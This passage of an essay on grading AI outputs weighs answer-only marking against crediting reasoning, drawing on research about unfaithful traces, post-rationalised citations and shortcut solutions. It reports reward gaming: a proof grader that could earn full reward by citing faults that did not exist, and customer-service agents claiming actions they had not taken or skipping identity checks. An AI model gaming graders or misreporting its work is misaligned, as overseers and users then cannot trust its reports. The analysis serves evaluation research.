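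Cost is therefore becoming a weaker reason to ignore the reasoning. The argument that grading reasoning is a matter of taste is stronger, at least for ordinary written proofs, because two graders who agree that 20 matches 20 may still disagree about how large a gap in a proof is acceptable.

### A strict reader can fail a valid method

An examiner who marks against a standard solution may take marks off a pupil who solves the problem by an unfamiliar route, because few of the expected steps appear. The rubric for human graders in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, gives 3 points out of 10 for the right answer and up to 7 for covering the steps of a standard solution. If that solution has six steps, a correct solution that shares only one of them gets 1.2 + 3 = 4.2 points. A solution that covers five of the steps but ends in the wrong answer gets 5.8, before deductions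 for its error.

Developers of AI agents have the same worry. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide to testing coding agents, advises against enforcing a rigid sequence of tool calls on complex tasks, because a model may take an unexpected but correct path. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of its models by rewarding correct answers and proper formatting, regardless of the content of the reasoning. It also skipped the usual earlier stage, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, because it hypothesized that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration" (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

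However, a test that fixes the expected result in advance can be just as unfair to an unexpected solution. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy in a τ²-bench booking problem. The customer would have been better off, but the model failed the evaluation as written.

Graders of reasoning can also try to allow for unfamiliar methods. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) calls a solution a "hack" only if it replaces the essential step with a shortcut that experts would not accept, so a solution can pass without resembling the reference solution.

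One of Ren and colleagues' own examples shows how difficult this is to apply. The problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby for primality, and multiplied candidate sequences until one matched. They count this as a hack because the model searched for the answer instead of deriving it.

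But every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so a match proves that the answer is correct and that there is no other. An examiner testing a particular technique from number theory might reasonably withhold the mark, while one testing whether the model could find the primes should give it. A grader with an answer key doesn't have to decide between these aims.

The argument would be stronger if people and programs that grade steps usually erred by being too strict. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes an automatic grader that erred in both directions. It gave a low score to a step that correctly converted 212 in base three to 23, and a high score to the claim that 481 is prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. The grader had learned from how often a model reached the right answer after a given step, so a correct step could get a low score if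 the model tended to make mistakes later.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that automatic step graders often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that its proof grader was too generous about as often as it was too harsh. These errors give reason to distrust step graders, but they do not show that the graders mainly punish originality.

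### The written reasoning may not be what produced the answer

If a model's written reasoning has little to do with how it got the answer, a grader who marks that reasoning is marking the wrong thing. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, urge researchers to stop calling the text a model writes before its answer "reasoning" or "thinking". They point out that developers often train models by rewarding correct final answers, which does not require the preceding text to be valid. That text may resemble human working simply because the model learned from examples of it.

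Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that trust in an answer should come from "verification of the correctness of the solution itself". In an experiment they ran, people who could not check a model's answers themselves were more likely to accept a wrong answer when they saw the model's trace or a summary of it than when they saw the answer alone.

Some of the main evidence comes from *Beyond Semantics*, in which Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace listed the squares in the order they were considered by A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. Because A* follows exact rules, a program could replay any trace a model wrote and catch an illegal move, such as a step into a wall.

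The researchers then trained a second model on the same 500,000 mazes and paths but swapped the traces, so that each maze was paired with the record of a search through a different one. On 1,000 new mazes of the same type, the model trained on correct traces found a valid path 79.9 percent of the time, the model trained on swapped traces 83.3 percent, and a third model, trained on paths without traces, 10.0 percent. None of the swapped-trace model's correct answers came with a valid trace.

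With mazes from a different generator, the swapped traces produced better results than the correct ones, 89.1 percent against 56.2 percent. Accuracy dipped when the researchers mixed correct and swapped traces in the same training set. They suggest that traces help a model by having a consistent pattern, whether or not the traces mean anything.

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a related experiment that trained a model on worked solutions with corrupted digits. Corrupting 70 percent of the digits, which can produce statements like "1+1=3", lowered the model's average accuracy by only 4.3 percentage points, but corrupting all of them reduced it to 2.7 percent.

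A later paper that Kambhampati co-wrote, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), makes the maze result look less general. The researchers trained small models on artificial school mathematics problems, such as finding the number of organs in a salt marsh from facts about its manatees and their organs. The training problems took up to 15 operations to solve, and the researchers also tested the models on longer ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in this experiment and in the first maze experiment.

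| Traces used in training | Mazes | Mathematics, up to 15 operations | Mathematics, 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79.9 | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| Swapped between problems | 83.3 | 81.7 | 16.5 |
| None | 10.0 | 87.6 | 18.0 |

In mathematics, training on swapped traces worked worse than training without traces. The 81.7 percent came mostly from short problems. On problems with 20 operations, the swapped-trace model did little better than the roughly 15 percent it would have scored by always answering 0. The model trained on correct traces did far better on these problems. Since the swapped traces had the same form, the difference must have come from the information the traces contained about the problem.

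Even so, that model's traces became less reliable as the problems got harder. The share of its correct answers that came with an invalid trace rose from 0.5 percent at 15 operations to 31.6 percent at 23. In just over half of those invalid traces, a reader could not see any fault without going back to the problem. Usually the arithmetic was correct but a step used the wrong quantity. This happened even though the model had learned only from valid traces and had no incentive to hide anything.

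Correct traces can also lead to wrong answers. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) trained small models to answer questions, using correct traces and correct answers. The models often wrote a correct trace followed by a wrong answer. For one model, this happened in 94.8 percent of cases on one dataset, but in only 5.5 percent on another. A grader who gave marks for steps could give such a model a high score for wrong answers.

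These experiments are good reason not to assume that a trace describes the computation behind an answer. They do not show that the traces of large commercial models are meaningless, because the models tested were small and, in the most striking cases, the researchers had deliberately corrupted the training data. Puduppully and colleagues say that their results do not extend directly to the most capable models, and that an invalid trace does not prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally.

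The argument also does not cover tool calls in a trace, which Kambhampati and colleagues exclude because a command to another program has a meaning outside the model. If a refund agent never calls the tool that verifies a customer's identity, it has skipped the check, whatever purpose its written reasoning served. A grader can therefore mark the agent down and still accept the whole argument about written reasoning.

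This argument also weakens the case for benchmark scores. If a grader cannot tell from a trace how a model reached its answer, the grader can tell even less from the answer alone. Verifying each solution is good advice for users who can do it, but it does not help a developer predict whether a model that got 90 test questions right will get the next one right.

### Whether luck and shortcuts average out

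Even if a single correct answer proves little, the total may still be trustworthy, because a model is very unlikely to guess a thousand answers correctly. For the related problem of random variation between runs, Google recommends that developers track pass rates over large batches instead of relying on single runs.

A larger test does make the score less random, but it does not remove the contribution of guessing. If a model properly solves a share s of the items and has a probability g of guessing each of the others correctly, its expected score is:

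s + (1 − s)g

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that solves 60 percent of the items and guesses the rest has an expected score of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70 percent. Adding more items of the same kind will bring its actual score closer to 70 percent, not 60.

This matters little for ranking if every model has the same g, because a model that solves more items still has a higher expected score. But a second model that solves 64 percent of the items and gets only 10 percent of the others right, perhaps because it often declines to guess, has an expected score of 67.6 percent. It would probably rank below the first model despite solving more items.

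Shortcuts are a bigger problem than guesses, because a shortcut that works on one item may work on many others. Crossing out the 6s correctly reduces 16/64, 166/664 and 1666/6664 to 1/4, and crossing out the 9s correctly reduces 19/95, 199/995 and 1999/9995 to 1/5. A pupil who knew only how to cross out digits would get full marks on a test of a thousand questions like these.

A larger test exposes the pupil only if the new questions include fractions for which the trick fails. Drawing questions at random from the 360 fractions discussed earlier would expose the pupil almost immediately. Benchmark designers rarely have a complete list of possible questions, so they have to anticipate the shortcuts. For agents, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) recommends making the required final state complex enough that an agent cannot reach it through trivial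 changes.

Results from Ren and colleagues suggest that shortcuts can affect which model ranks first. They had a panel of three models check solutions to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems and flag those that relied on shortcuts. The panel flagged from 8.2 to 44.1 percent of correct answers, depending on the model that wrote them. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of the eleven models at 48.1 percent, ahead of Kimi-K3 at 46.9 percent. Without the flagged answers, Kimi-K3 led by 41.7 to 38.0 percent.

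Some of those flags may be as debatable as the one for the six primes, and the panel's rules favoured its own members. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rose from fifth place to second, was on the panel. No model judged its own work, so only two models judged Gemini's solutions, and both had to agree to flag one. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3 were not on the panel, so two votes out of three were enough to flag one of theirs. The change at the top is therefore harder to dismiss than Gemini's rise.

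## The case for crediting any answer the record supports

A customer asks a model if they can cancel a software contract on thirty days' notice. The model says yes and cites clause 4. That clause only sets a thirty-day deadline for paying invoices, but clause 9 lets the customer cancel at any time on thirty days' written notice. A grader who applies the record rule gives the model credit because of clause 9, just as a Florida court would uphold a correct ruling on a ground the judge had missed.

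Looking for support also tests the answer key. If nobody can find anything in the contract that lets the customer cancel, the key may be wrong.

A grader can apply the rule without knowing anything about how the model works. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls a source corroborative if its content backs a statement, whether or not the model used it. The same sources would corroborate the same answer from a different model.

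### What counts as the record

An appellate court receives its record from the trial court, but an evaluation's designer has to choose one. The record could be the documents supplied with the question, those documents plus whatever the model retrieved, the model's own trace, or everything anyone knows. Whether the contract answer gets credit depends on this choice, as the table shows.

| Where clause 9 is | Documents supplied | Documents supplied or retrieved | The model's trace | All that is known |
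|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the supplied documents and quoted in the trace | Credit | Credit | Credit | Credit |
| In the supplied documents but not in the trace | Credit | Credit | No credit | Credit |
| In a document the model retrieved but did not quote | No credit | Credit | No credit | Credit |
| In a file the model never opened | No credit | No credit | No credit | Credit |

Limiting the record to the supplied documents makes sense when the task is to read one contract. That limit is unfair to an agent whose task includes searching for documents, so the record for agents should normally include what they retrieved. But an agent with web access might find the benchmark's answers online, and a record that included them would support every correct answer. Designers can exclude them by limiting the record to what *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) calls "benchmark-authorized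 information".

The trace is a poor record because the model writes it. If the trace counted as evidence, the model could support any answer by inventing a principle, as in the flawed solution to the toy vehicle problem. A grader could limit the record to passages that the trace quotes accurately from real documents, but then the model would get credit only for support it had noticed, which is close to the sound-reasons rule.

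If the record includes everything that is known, every true answer that anyone can support passes. A model that guessed "yes" without seeing the contract would get credit because clause 9 supports that answer. The record rule would then give the same grades as the answer-only rule, except where the answer key is wrong.

The most useful record for most evaluations is therefore the material the model was given or retrieved with permission. Graders also need ordinary background knowledge, such as arithmetic and the meanings of words, to tell whether that material supports an answer.

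### The contract answer under all four rules

Suppose the model received the whole contract. The answer-only rule gives credit because the answer matches the key, "yes", and the record rule gives credit because clause 9 supports that answer. The sound-reasons rule gives none, because a deadline for paying invoices doesn't affect whether the customer can cancel.

The actual-reasons rule gives no credit either. The model may have relied on clause 9 and written the wrong number. In that case, the reason on the page would not be the one that produced the answer, though a grader who could see the slip might want to forgive it.

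Suppose the model cites clause 9, but would have answered yes whatever the contract said, because most similar contracts in its training data allowed cancellation on thirty days' notice. The sound-reasons rule now gives credit, and only the actual-reasons rule withholds it. In systems that answer from documents, researchers have studied both citations that do not support the answer and citations that support it but did not produce it.

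### How graders treat a right answer with a wrong citation

Many commercial systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program selects passages from a collection and a language model uses them to write an answer, often with citations. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three RAG tools for legal research, one from LexisNexis and two from Thomson Reuters. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions, registered them publicly before the test, and marked the responses by hand.

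They first marked each response as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They then called a correct response grounded if it cited valid sources for its main claims, misgrounded if the cited sources did not support them, and ungrounded if it cited nothing. For example, a response that cites Miranda v. Arizona for the U.S. constitutional right to same-sex marriage is correct but misgrounded, because that case is about police questioning.

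Magesh and colleagues count both false and misgrounded answers as hallucinations. By this measure, the tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of the questions. The record rule would have credited some of those answers, but the combined figure does not show how many.

They treat an ungrounded answer less harshly, as incomplete, because it makes no false claim about a source. A model that answers "yes" therefore scores higher than one that answers "yes, under clause 4" when clause 4 is the wrong source. Like the pupil who writes only 1/4, the model has an incentive to give only the answer.

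The study also shows how much the choice of record matters. Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it matches the passages the system retrieved. Magesh and colleagues require it to match the law that governs the question, so an accurate summary of a case from the wrong jurisdiction counts as misgrounded. Their standard suits a lawyer who needs the applicable law. The usual standard would help a developer find out whether an error came from the search program or the language model.

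Even with a clear standard, support can be a matter of degree. Magesh and colleagues marked citations to overruled cases as misgrounded, but acknowledged that such a case might still give a lawyer a useful starting point.

Another option is to mark the answer and the citations separately. Vals' *VLAIR* (2025), a comparison of four AI products and a group of lawyers on 200 legal research questions, gave 50 percent of the score for accuracy, 40 percent for citations and 10 percent for presentation. Under this scheme, a well-presented and fully correct answer whose citations are all irrelevant would score:

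0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.6

Such an answer gets 60 percent. It would get full credit under the record rule, while Magesh and colleagues would count it as a hallucination. Separate marks also show differences that a single mark would hide. The specialist legal products and ChatGPT were almost equally accurate, at about 80 percent, but the legal products scored six points higher on average for their citations.

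Graders must also decide what to do with a claim that the record neither supports nor contradicts. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) checked the individual claims in answers from eight systems. On questions about European data protection law, one system that used GPT-5 made at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 36.2 percent of its answers, and at least one contradicted claim in 5.3 percent. The size of this gap is uncertain because some other systems have a higher rate for contradicted claims alone than for both kinds together, which should be impossible if the combined rate includes every contradicted claim.

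The record rule is easier to defend if a bad citation is usually a labelling mistake and not a sign of a bad answer. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) provides some evidence for this from biomedical research questions. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4 percent supported the claim, 46.7 percent partly supported it and 15.9 percent pointed to the wrong paper. Answers with wrong-paper citations were not detectably worse grounded in other respects, although according to the paper this does not prove that wrong-paper citations and poor grounding are unrelated.

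But a claim can be wrong even when its citation links to a relevant page. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested research reports written by 14 models. More than 94 percent of the strongest models' links worked and more than 80 percent led to relevant pages, yet factual accuracy was only 39 to 77 percent. A grader who applies the record rule therefore has to read the source, not just check that it exists and is on topic.

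### Citations that support an answer but did not produce it

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then looks for a document that agrees and cites it. They call the citation correct because the document supports the answer, but unfaithful because the document did not influence it. Their term for this is post-rationalisation.

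To test for it, they asked Command R+, a model built to answer from documents, to answer real questions using five retrieved passages. They then copied a few words from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a passage it had not cited for that statement, and asked again. A model that cited passages for their meaning should have ignored the added words. Command R+ cited the altered passage 12 percent of the time when that passage was random, and 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited.

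The 57 percent figure comes from a test designed to provoke unfaithful citations, although people often take it to mean that most citations are unfaithful. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a comparison in which they planted nothing. In their main test, the planted words attracted the citation for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3 percent on a set based on other web pages.

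In another version of the test, they planted the words in a passage that the model already cited for something else. The model cited such passages every time without the planted words and in 79 to 90 percent of cases with them, so the second figure would have been misleading without the comparison.

One of their examples shows how loosely an answer and its citation can be connected. When asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, even though the article was still available.

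In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested where a model's answer came from. They took a number or date that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false value, and its memory if it repeated the original. Across six small open models, between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the answers they could classify came from memory. In one case, the altered passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but the model gave the true date, 1977, and still cited the passages.

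These rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. For one model, 4.6 percent of answers came from memory when the false date was two to five years from the true one, and 16.3 percent did when it was more than a century away. A model that rejects an absurd date may be showing good judgement, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to how often models ignore their sources.

Abbas and colleagues also found that software for checking whether a passage supports a claim could not detect whether a model had answered from memory or from the passages. They explain that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. This is plausible in ordinary use, but in their experiment they had removed the remembered value from every passage, so no citation could agree. The software had missed a contradiction between the answer and the cited passage, which a careful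 human reader could have caught.

Under the record rule, a source can support an answer whether or not it influenced that answer. The customer who looks up clause 9 can rely on it to cancel the contract, even if the model never read it. Wallat and colleagues worry that unfaithful citations create misplaced trust, which is a good reason to be cautious about the model's next answer. If the customer later signs a contract with a sixty-day notice period, a model that answers from memory may still give the notice period as thirty days.

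### When the grader should refuse credit

Florida courts will not uphold every decision that might have been right, and graders can adopt similar limits. The first is that the grader should not have to find new facts. Suppose clause 9 lets the customer cancel only if it has paid all its invoices, and nothing the model saw shows whether it has. Even if the grader could confirm payment by calling the accounts department, the record would not adequately support the model's answer. The grader should withhold credit, just as the appellate court in Robertson should not have relied on a ground that nobody had developed at trial.

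Graders should also not make a judgment call that the model never made. Suppose clause 9 allows cancellation only if the service has been "seriously deficient", and the file contains an outage log. The model answers yes, cites clause 4 and never discusses the outages. If two careful lawyers could disagree about whether the outages were serious enough, a grader who decides that they were is making the model's decision for it. The majority in Caballero-Quinones refused to do this for a trial judge. Refusing credit is harder to justify if the service never worked at all, because then only one answer is reasonable.

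The grader must also read the rest of the record, because other parts of it may show that the answer is wrong. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that graders should compare each important legal claim with the authority a model left out as well as the authority it cited. Its example is an answer that cites a real federal rule for a thirty-day appeal deadline but states the deadline too broadly. The same rule allows sixty days in a civil case if the federal government is a party. In the contract, clause 12 might prevent cancellation during the first year, so a grader who stopped reading at clause 9 could credit a wrong answer.

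None of this applies if the question asks for the source. If the customer had asked which clause allows it to cancel, "clause 4" would be the wrong answer.

### Whether the grader ends up doing the model's work

The main objection to the record rule is that the grader may do the work that the evaluation was supposed to test. If the contract is sixty pages long and the grader spends an hour finding clause 9, the model gets credit for the grader's research. A less patient grader would have failed the same answer. A model that answered yes to every question about cancellation would also earn a mark each time a grader found a clause that supported the answer.

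Designers can reduce the inconsistency by doing the research once, in advance. For the Vals study, law firms supplied reference answers and sources so that evaluators would not have to research each question. The evaluators could still depart from a reference answer that was slightly wrong or incomplete. Preparing references in advance makes marking faster and more consistent, but people still find the support for an answer, rather than the AI that gave it.

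Using another model to do the search is risky because models are poor at telling whether a source supports a particular point. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), leading models accepted 40 to 63 percent of citations that were on the right legal topic but made a different point. A grader with this weakness might accept clause 4 itself, since it also mentions thirty days.

Automatic checkers can also make the opposite mistake. For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 caught 84.4 percent of the errors, but its F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms, was only 55.0 percent. If both figures cover the same decisions, about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

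Supporters of the record rule can reply that the grader's help is acceptable when the goal is to decide whether to use an answer. The customer wants to know whether it can cancel. Once somebody has found clause 9, it knows that it can, and asking the model for the same answer with a better citation would be the kind of waste Frankfurter described in Chenery I. This reply is convincing where a person reviews every answer before anyone acts on it, since the reviewer would have to look for support anyway.

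The argument for crediting the answer is less convincing when the user also needs a correct citation. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that courts have sanctioned lawyers and people representing themselves for citing authorities that do not exist or do not support their arguments, and it cites a public tracker listing 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. A lawyer cannot file a correct argument that cites the wrong case, so someone has to fix the citation before the answer is usable.

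The reply also fails when nobody will review the answers. A company that plans to send a model's answers straight to customers needs to know how often the model finds clause 9 without help, but a score under the record rule also counts cases where only the grader found it.

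## The case for requiring sound reasoning

The trial judge who miscounted the days in the car crash lawsuit did the parties no harm, because the defendant would have won anyway. But a judge who miscounts days may later throw out another lawsuit that the plaintiff filed in time and should have won.

The main argument for requiring sound reasoning is that an appeal settles one case, whereas an evaluation uses a sample of cases to predict others. The tipsy coachman rule is a sensible way to decide whether a judgment should stand, but it reveals little about how good the judge is. The examiner already has the answers to the test questions, so the score is useful for estimating how the model will do on questions that nobody has answered yet. A method that happened to work on the test may not work on those.

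### Whether affirmance rates are a fair measure of judges

Some states do use appeals to measure judges. Alaskans vote every few years on whether to keep their judges, and the Alaska Judicial Council tells them how often appellate courts upheld each judge's rulings. For the council's *Appellate Affirmance Report* (2026), staff read the appellate decisions, counted the issues in each and calculated the percentage affirmed. Judges of the superior court, the state's main trial court, averaged 77 percent between 2020 and 2025. The council rated anything above 85 percent as excellent.

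Staff do not count an issue as affirmed if the appellate court reversed the ruling, vacated it or sent it back. By that definition, the judge who miscounted the days would score 100 percent for the case. Bad reasoning sometimes lowers the score. One Anchorage judge lost credit in a divorce case because he rejected the most recent evidence of a home's value without explaining why. But a judge apparently loses no credit for a bad reason when the appellate court can supply a better one.

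The council warns readers not to rely too heavily on these figures. Eleven of the sixteen superior court judges up for a vote in 2026 had fewer than ten cases reviewed, which the council considers too few to be reliable. Judges who hear mostly criminal cases also tend to look better, partly because appellate courts defer heavily to trial judges on sentencing.

Another problem, according to Newman (1992) in *A Study of Appellate Reversals*, is that a reversal rate does not measure the quality of either the trial courts or the appellate courts. Newman, a federal appellate judge, was responding to a trial judge who had complained that a 14 percent reversal rate proved something was seriously wrong with one or the other. He then reviewed 2,025 of his own court's decisions and found that 491 had changed the trial court's judgment in some way. That was 24 percent of the appeals, but only about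 1 percent of the cases the trial courts had closed in the same period. Losing parties mostly appealed when they had some prospect of winning, and most of the reversals he read involved debatable points of law.

A benchmark avoids several of these problems because every model gets the same questions and there are usually plenty of them. It still has the problem of the miscounted days, which adding more questions does not solve.

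### How unsound successes can reverse a ranking

A simple formula shows when this affects a comparison between models. Suppose a model answers a share A of the test items correctly, and a share s of those correct answers are unsound successes. Someone then changes each item, for example by putting in new numbers. The model solves the changed version with probability p if its first success was sound, and with probability q if it was unsound. The share of all items that the model can be expected to solve both times is:

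A[(1 − s)p + sq]

Let p be 0.95 and q be 0.30. Model X gets 90 percent of the original items right, but 40 percent of its correct answers are unsound. Model Y gets only 80 percent right, and 5 percent of its correct answers are unsound. The formula gives:

Model X: 0.90 × (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30) = 0.62

Model Y: 0.80 × (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.30) = 0.73

Model X leads by ten points on the original test and trails by eleven on the changed one. These inputs are invented, and the table shows that the result depends heavily on q.

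| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| All correct answers | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Sound successes only | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Solved both times if q = 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Solved both times if q = 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Solved both times if q = 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

The two models are tied when q is about 0.65. Above that, Model X is ahead again, and an evaluator who had insisted on sound reasoning would have picked the wrong model.

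Rewriting the formula as A[p − s(p − q)] makes the reason clearer. Unsound successes matter for prediction only to the extent that q is lower than p. If p and q are equal, a grader can ignore the reasoning, however bad it looks, without making the prediction worse. Only experiments with changed problems can show how much p and q differ for real models.

The formula leaves out items that a model failed the first time. If both models were equally likely to solve changed versions of those items, Model Y would gain more because it failed more of them.

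A single value of q also hides differences between kinds of bad reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts a solution's reasoning as correct only if every step follows from the problem and the steps before it. The flaws it covers include guesses, circular arguments and calculation slips. A correct guess gives no particular reason to expect the model to be right again. But the model that wrote 16 for the long side of a right triangle, and then used the correct value of 13, would probably do almost as well on the next triangle as a model that made no slip. A grader who wants to predict performance should therefore record the kind of flaw in each solution.

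### Why changing the questions may not be enough

A supporter of outcome-only grading could accept all of this and still see no need to read the reasoning. If the worry is that a method will fail on changed questions, the evaluator can change the questions and grade the new answers against a new key.

Evaluators should follow this suggestion where they can, but it is hard to know what to change. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her keynote at a 2025 AI conference, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Observers suspected that the horse's trainer was giving it the answers. But Hans could still answer when the trainer was absent, and a 1904 study concluded that his abilities were genuine.

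In 1907, the psychologist Oscar Pfungst worked out how the horse Hans got his answers. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. He had been watching for slight changes of expression that showed him when to stop tapping. Removing the trainer was a reasonable test, but Hans passed it because anyone else who knew the answer gave the same signals. Pfungst needed some idea of Hans's method before he could design a test that Hans would fail.

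Mitchell thinks AI researchers are not curious enough about this. Most report accuracy on a benchmark without testing whether the model gives the same answer twice, copes with variations or solves the problems in the way the benchmark assumes. She says these benchmarks often lack what psychologists call construct validity, which a test has if it accurately measures the general ability it is meant to measure.

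A model's own explanation can suggest which variation to try. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues gave models puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers also asked the models to state the rule in words.

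In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. The models received the colours as numbers, and Claude Sonnet 4 returned the second smallest of the numbers that appeared least often. That rule fitted all the examples and gave the right output. But the numbers were arbitrary labels, so anyone who reads the rule can see that renumbering the colours might break it. An evaluator who saw only the output might have tried many other changes before renumbering the colours.

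Beger and colleagues distinguish Claude's rule from incorrect ones, placing it in a separate category for rules that work on the examples without capturing the intended idea. Someone applying the sound-reasons rule would have to decide whether that counts as valid, much as a grader has to decide whether searching for six primes is a legitimate way to find them. For prediction, it is more useful to ask whether the rule would still work under the changes the model is likely to meet in use.

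### When the reasons are part of the job

Sometimes the reasons matter even if q equals p, because they are part of what the user asked for. A doctor who takes over a patient needs to know why a colleague prescribed a drug, since that affects when to stop it. A client who has to persuade a court needs the lawyer's argument as well as the conclusion. American law already imposes such a requirement on federal agencies, which under Chenery must defend their decisions in court using the reasons they gave when they made them.

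The case for requiring sound reasoning is clearest in mathematical proof. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that DeepSeek built to write proofs. The company had trained an earlier model by rewarding correct answers regardless of the reasoning. Shao and colleagues objected to that method because a model can reach a correct answer through flawed logic or lucky errors, and because a request to prove a theorem may have no final number to check. They reported that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted invalid proofs as correct.

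They first trained a model to grade proofs. It gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound overall logic but minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had already scored the training proofs on the same scale, and the main part of the reward measured how closely the model agreed with them:

reward = 1 − |model's score − expert's score|

This setup graded the grader only on its scores. Shao and colleagues noticed that the model could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while citing faults that did not exist. They trained a second model to check whether the faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by its verdict. The average quality of the first model's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores were no more accurate than before, so checking only the scores would have missed the improvement.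 The size of the improvement is less certain, because the second model both supplied part of the reward and measured the result.

Shao and colleagues then used the grader to train a model that writes proofs. Mathematicians gave its best efforts 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates in which the top human scored 90. Grading proofs during training is therefore compatible with excellent results, but it is hard to say how much it contributed, because the system also used a lot of computing power during the test. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 attempted proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best of them for up to 16 rounds.

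In customer service, following the company's procedure is the equivalent of giving a valid proof. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, regraded the airline and retail tasks in *τ-bench*. They counted a success only if the agent also met all six of their conditions, including obeying the company's policy, describing it accurately and not claiming to have done things it had not done.

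Applying the conditions reversed the order of two models in the retail tasks. Mistral-Large-3 scored 68 percent and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61 percent on outcomes alone, but with the conditions applied they scored 16 and 27 percent. GPT-5 was the judge and also ranked first of the three models tested, so it may have favoured itself, but that would not obviously affect the order of the other two. The researchers checked 150 of its judgements by hand and agreed with 134.

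Supporters of outcome-only grading could accommodate some of these conditions by defining the outcome more broadly, since a customer who hears the wrong refund policy has received wrong information. This would be harder for the skipped identity check, because skipping it does a genuine customer no harm.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all violations as equally serious. An agent that misstates a minor rule loses as much credit as one that takes a forbidden action. A company could reasonably weight violations differently, although skipping a few steps, such as checking identity before paying out money, should probably be an automatic fail.

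### Marks for method

School exams reward reasoning through method marks. The exam boards AQA and Pearson Edexcel give these marks for an approach that could lead to the right answer, and give separate marks for accuracy.

Suppose a question asks pupils to simplify 16/64, with one mark for the method and one for the answer. A pupil who divides the top and bottom by 16 but miscalculates and writes 1/3 can get the method mark. A pupil whose working shows the sixes crossed out to give 1/4 can get nothing, even though 1/4 is correct. It is reasonable to give the first pupil more marks because dividing by a common factor works on other fractions, while crossing out matching digits usually doesn't. Given 13/39, the first pupil will probably get the correct answer, 1/3, and the second will cross out the threes and get 1/9.

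Method marks can give credit for sound reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. None of the four crediting rules does this, because they apply only to correct answers. When Beger and colleagues showed the coloured grids to OpenAI's o3 as images, it produced the correct output for 29.2 percent of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0 percent. It often seemed to identify the rule but then fail to draw the answer, in some cases because it got the size of the grid wrong. Outcome-only grading therefore made o3 look worse at abstract reasoning than it was when the grids were images, and better than it was when they were numbers.

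Some graders have good reason to give no credit for method. A prompt in *$V_1$* (2026) tells an AI grader to rate a mathematics solution solely on its final answer. The grader may read the reasoning, but only to help decide whether to trust the answer. That is the right instruction for someone who has no answer key and wants to use the answer. But a teacher deciding what a pupil should study next would want marks for method.

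### Who needs the actual reasons

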